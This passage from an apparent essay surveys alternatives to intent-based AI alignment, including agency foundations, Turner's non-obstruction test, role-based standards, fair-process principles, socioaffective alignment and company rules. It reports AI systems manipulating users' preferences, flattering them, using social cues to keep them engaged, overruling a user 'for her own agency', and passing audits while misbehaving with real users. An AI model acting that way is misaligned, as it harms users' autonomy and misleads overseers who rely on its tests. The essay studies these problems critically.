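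The total also depends on how someone divides the list into items. Splitting "speaking Italian" into "talking to Italians" and "reading Italian novels", each worth 6, makes the same evenings of television appear to do much more damage.

Asking an AI system to make the estimates protects them from the teacher's changed tastes but makes them harder to check. Suppose the system wrongly concludes that she will have fewer options if she leaves her job, discourages her from leaving, and she complains. If, as Mitelut and colleagues argue, people often fail to notice what is happening to their own agency, her complaint is weak evidence that the system has made a mistake. The system could then overrule her using a measure meant to protect her control over her life.

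Mitelut and colleagues present the idea as the start of a research programme they call agency foundations. They still want to know, for example, how a neural network might represent a person's agency and whether anyone could express human rights as algorithms. In *Position* they say only that long-term agency "may be a more robust standard" than intent. They also object to systems aligned *solely* to intent, so their proposal is best understood as an addition to intent alignment. To be useful, the teacher's system would still need to find out what she wants.

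### Would she have got what she wanted without it?

In 2020 the alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed a related standard, non-obstruction, that avoids adding up the values of different goals. He argued that people want AI systems to be corrigible (to let people correct them and not to manipulate people) because such systems usually leave people able to get what they want, whatever that turns out to be.

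The definition compares the world with the system switched on and the world with it switched off. For a chosen set *S* of goals, the system is non-obstructive if

*V*ₚ(on) ≥ *V*ₚ(off) for every goal *P* in *S*,

where *V*ₚ is how well a person would do by the standard of goal *P* if *P* were her goal and she pursued it with her actual abilities. A machine that always serves pancakes obstructs anyone who could otherwise have had the doughnuts she prefers. A machine that hands people money and switches itself off is helpful for a very wide range of goals, and it needs no information about which goal anyone has.

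Non-obstruction handles the teacher's case better than the sum does. Someone who wanted quiet evenings could cancel the Italian class, so a system that booked it would not obstruct her. Someone who wanted to learn Italian but shared the teacher's weakness for a good plot would, because of the crime series, end up speaking less Italian with the system than without it. The system therefore obstructs her. A rule against deliberate, hidden influence would miss this, because the system never meant to change her and hid nothing from her.

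Turner suggests a similar test for manipulation. If you ask an AI system to help you choose a pair of shoes, and you would have ended up with blue shoes whatever kind you had wanted at the start, the system has probably manipulated you. You can apply this test without knowing what the system intended or deciding whether blue shoes are a good choice.

The slanted news about the marsh fails this test, because residents who wanted to keep the marsh lose it. But the true warning about mosquitoes can fail as well. If *S* describes a resident's goal simply as the marsh surviving, she does worse once the system has told everyone, including her, about the disease. She does better only if *S* describes her goal more fully, as keeping the marsh unless it endangers her children. Somebody has to decide how fully to describe people's goals, and that person needs some of the insight an ideal adviser would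 have into what people really care about.

A critic of Turner's proposal found a similar problem. For example, a student hasn't decided whether to become a surgeon or a researcher. Her present course is perfect for surgery but only 40% as good as it could be for research. An AI system knows of another course that would be 99% as good for surgery and much better for research. If the system expects her to switch when it tells her, telling her would slightly reduce what she could achieve as a surgeon. Strict non-obstruction therefore forbids telling her, even though she would surely want to know.

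Turner agreed that this was a problem and suggested a margin, so that a system might have to preserve, say, 98% of what people could achieve towards each goal without it. The system could then tell the student about the other course. But somebody has to choose the margin, as with λ, and it again allows small losses in exchange for gains elsewhere. If people used several systems with the same margin, one after another, the losses could add up.

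The comparison with "off" also creates difficulties. If another AI system would have destroyed the world anyway, a system that destroys it first does not count as obstructing anyone. Turner thought this was a silly baseline, though his critic doubted that anyone could define a clean alternative. The result also depends on how competent people are. If the test assumes that people will use their opportunities wisely, a system that surrounds them with traps can pass, provided a sufficiently clever person could have avoided the traps.

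Turner accepts that groups of non-obstructive systems could together still push society in a bad direction. He also says that *V*ₚ would be extremely hard to calculate. He offers non-obstruction as a way to think about what people want from AI and does not suggest that developers train systems on it.

Non-obstruction would be too weak to replace intent alignment, because a system that did nothing would satisfy it. One commenter made this point to Turner, arguing that intent alignment gets people a system that makes their lives better. Turner describes non-obstruction as a weak form of impact alignment, and thinks building systems with good intentions is one way to achieve it.

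This approach reduces the dependence on human verdicts. People still have to choose the set of goals *S*, and they will want to exclude some, such as torture. But they can choose before the system has had a chance to influence them, and if *S* is broad enough, they don't have to know which goal in it is really theirs.

### What would a good assistant do?

People often judge professionals by the standards of their job. A pharmacist who sells a customer a dangerous quantity of sleeping pills has done her job badly, even if the customer is happy. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems should likewise follow "normative standards appropriate to their social roles", and that everyone with a stake in a role should help negotiate its standards.

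"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues against what it calls the preferentist approach, which treats preferences as the basic facts about what people value. According to the paper, people usually construct their preferences from deeper reasons and values. Standard decision theory explains how to satisfy a set of preferences but gives little guidance on whether anyone ought to have them. Alignment therefore can't consist only of matching someone's preferences.

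Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still have developers use ratings for some purposes. Someone buying groceries can usually weigh quality against cost, and a single score can represent that trade-off well enough. They also point out that raters in RLHF typically judge whether something is good of its kind, such as how well a reply follows the instructions. A model trained to predict these judgements hasn't learned what would be good for the user over the next ten years, so it is a poor guide for a system that will assist her for that long. For a general assistant, they would use the ideal of a good assistant as the target.

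Standards based on roles can distinguish cases that ratings cannot. Carroll and colleagues' model assigns identical numbers to Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, and Diana, whom a trainer can nudge into exercising. But encouraging reluctant people to exercise is a large part of a trainer's job, while most people would not give a recommender system the job of changing their view of reality. The standards of a role can also protect people other than the operator. A chatbot that makes lonely customers more dependent because its company wants it to would still be a bad companion, and if customers had helped set the standard, the company could not excuse the chatbot's behavior by citing its own wishes.

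The proposal works less well for roles that are new or disreputable. Doctors have argued about their duties for centuries, but people have little experience working out what an AI companion owes to someone who talks to it every night. A system could also excel as a high-pressure salesman, so people would still have to judge whether the role itself is a good one, and they could get that wrong.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider whether AI systems could do some of the moral reasoning. Logicians have developed formal methods for working out which norms follow from others and which arguments withstand objections. Developers might use these methods to check a long chain of reasoning that a person could not easily follow, or to generate consistent examples for training. The researchers acknowledge that people will ultimately have to test the formal theories against human judgements. The advantage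 is that people can take their time examining a general rule, while a rater may have three minutes to judge each answer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also describe a kind of agent that would have less reason to influence the people it serves. Most models of rational choice assume that an agent can rank any two outcomes. They propose agents that can rank outcomes within a given sequence of contexts but can't compare outcomes across different sequences. Such an agent would do its best in whatever context it found itself, but would have no reliable tendency to bring about one context instead of another.

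If the news service treated its reader's tastes as part of the context, it would choose careful reports for the original reader and angry ones for the changed reader. It would not rank one reader above the other, so the angry reader's higher ratings would give it no incentive to change the original one. It might still change the reader by accident, as might other schemes that remove only the incentive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to build such agents at scale.

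The critics' main proposal is that an AI system should generally aim to meet the standard for its role, rather than to match preferences. On this view, trying to do what its operator wants isn't enough to make a system aligned. The operator's wishes still matter, but they matter because the role requires the system to take them seriously, and an assistant that ignored them would be a poor assistant. The standard for a role is also harder for one system to change than one person's opinion is. It could still change, though. If most people grew up with assistants that flattered them, they might come to think that a good assistant flatters.

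### Rules that people could accept as fair

Negotiating the standards for a role requires a way to deal with disagreement. Gabriel and Keeling (2025) make this central to their account in *A Matter of Principle*. They criticise two popular answers to what AI should be aligned with: human intentions, and the formula that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both are incomplete because neither gives a system enough guidance when it works in many fields and its actions affect several parties. They also think that supporters of both have offered the wrong kind of justification.

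Gabriel and Keeling argue that AI should be aligned with principles produced by a fair process, which people could accept despite having different values. For example, if a landlord uses an AI system to choose tenants and it rejects a family, the landlord's intentions may explain the decision, but the family can reasonably ask why those intentions should settle the matter.

In 2020, Gabriel had discussed three ways of finding such principles. One is to look for principles that people with different outlooks already share, perhaps in the doctrine of human rights. Another is to use the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" and consider what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, and so couldn't design the rules to suit themselves. The third is to combine people's different views by voting or a similar procedure.

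These methods depend on human verdicts in different ways. A vote records what people think at the time, and an AI system may have influenced them. The persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded months later, so a second vote after a delay would remove some of this influence, but not the influence of systems that people talk to every day. The veil of ignorance is harder to tamper with because no actual person has to stand behind it. But as with other forms of reflective judgement, somebody has to work out what people would choose under those conditions, and philosophers have disagreed about that for decades.

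Großmann accepts that aligning AI with the results of a fair process is more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct. He objects that this approach moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. People would have to agree on who takes part, whether future generations count, and how large a majority it takes to overrule a minority.

Großmann is right that the problem moves, but the new problem may be easier. People who disagree bitterly about abortion or taxation often accept the same elections and courts, even after they lose. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) draws this parallel with democracy, and favours principles that result from fair social deliberation and that people actively endorse. It also allows these principles to vary with local customs and with the activity. Großmann's objection is stronger on a global scale, because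 no procedure for making rules is as widely accepted everywhere, and a popular AI system may serve people in nearly every country.

Present training methods fall well short of such a process. In a 2025 article, Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three of them: crowdsourcing people's moral opinions, RLHF, in which paid raters choose between a model's answers, and constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow written principles. According to MINT Research's summary of the article, they concluded that where people reasonably disagree about a moral question, none of these methods gives enough reason to believe a model's answer is right, or gives that answer political legitimacy.

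Even fair principles leave much undecided. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that someone always has to interpret a general principle before applying it to a case. It cites findings that the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial share of the paired answers used to train models. For example, a worried patient who asks about a test result may need both to hear the truth and to be calmed, and the principles may not specify which matters more.

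*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls the freedom to make such choices "alignment discretion" and proposes ways to measure it. The researchers applied their measures to hh-rlhf and PKU-SafeRLHF, two public datasets, to find out which principles annotators had implicitly put first. They compare annotators to judges, who also apply abstract rules to awkward cases. But the researchers think current methods give annotators too much discretion with too little scrutiny, and warn of "alignment-washing", in which a respectable list of principles makes a system look more ethical than it is.

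Fair principles would replace the operator's intention as the final standard, since a landlord's system should obey the landlord only as far as the principles allow. People still have to use judgement to interpret the principles, but the principles give others something to check that interpretation against. If an annotator always chooses soothing answers over true ones, a critic can point to the principle of honesty and ask for a reason, which she wouldn't owe anyone if she were only reporting what she likes.

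### Looking at the relationship

Principles of this kind mostly concern what a system does. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers should also consider the relationship that forms between a system and its user. They call their proposal "socioaffective alignment". A person who talks to the same AI companion for months is likely to change, and the companion adapts to her, so the relationship partly shapes her preferences.

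Some critics describe a form of reward hacking in which a system uses social cues to keep a user talking, get good ratings or obtain personal information, to the detriment of her longer-term well-being. For example, an AI companion might say how sad it is that she has to go. This is not a false claim about the world in the usual sense, and she may enjoy hearing it. Any harm would lie in what happens to her other relationships over the following year.

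Kirk and colleagues draw on psychological research which holds that people need to feel competent, act autonomously and have close relationships. This gives them a standard other than the user's own ratings. A researcher could find out whether a user sees her friends less often than before, or can still write a difficult letter without help. But these observations don't settle whether the user is better off. A housebound man may talk to his AI companion for five hours a day because it is the best part of his life, and a user who sees less of her friends may have had unpleasant friends. Kirk and colleagues say that developers have to face such tensions, including the one between what someone wants now and what is good for her later.

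Socioaffective alignment supplements the other definitions by adding that a system should take into account its effects on the user over time. Someone still has to decide which changes in a relationship are bad. The user knows the relationship best but is also the person the AI companion has influenced most.

### Developers' written rules

Some of these ideas already appear in documents that AI companies write to guide their models' behaviour. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says the model should not influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It treats discomfort about disclosing an attempt to influence someone as a warning sign. It also prohibits Claude from manipulating users against their own interests on behalf of the businesses that deploy it, so it protects users whom a definition based on those businesses' intent would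 leave out.

The constitution applies a form of reflective judgement to dependence, treating reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it herself, in which case Claude can just provide it. If she has said she wants to improve her programming, Claude should take that into account. This rule is sensible in ordinary cases, but in hard ones it has the same difficulties as other forms of reflective judgement, and Claude itself has to predict what the person would endorse.

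OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, tells its models not to be sycophantic and not to pursue their own agenda by steering users, whether through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world, which discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

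Both companies still want a model that is mainly helpful to the people it works for. The rules on manipulation and autonomy limit how it may help them, so in practice developers have added constraints to an intent-based aim rather than replaced it.

Writing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update. The study that found Claude confirming some users' delusions used conversations from December 2025, a month before Anthropic published its current constitution, so it can't show whether that document has made a difference.

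*HumanAgencyBench*, a set of tests published in 2025 by Benjamin Sturgeon, Daniel Samuelson and colleagues, measured several of the relevant behaviours, including whether AI assistants encourage users to learn, leave important decisions to them, keep suitable social boundaries and avoid manipulating their values. Overall, the assistants supported users' agency to a low or moderate degree, and more capable models weren't consistently better. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a single score for "agency" would have hidden the problem that matters most here. Companies have since replaced the models tested. Language models also played the users and graded the answers, and their grading can be wrong.

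Razeghi identifies another reason a model might pass such a test and still break the rules. An auditor may test whether a model correctly judges a fixed set of answers, many of which it would never have written. This can miss failures that appear only in the answers the model gives to real users. For example, a model might correctly label a clingy goodbye as manipulative when an auditor shows it one, then write something similar late at night to a user who has just said she should go to bed. To detect this failure, the auditor would need a sample of the model's own late-night conversations.
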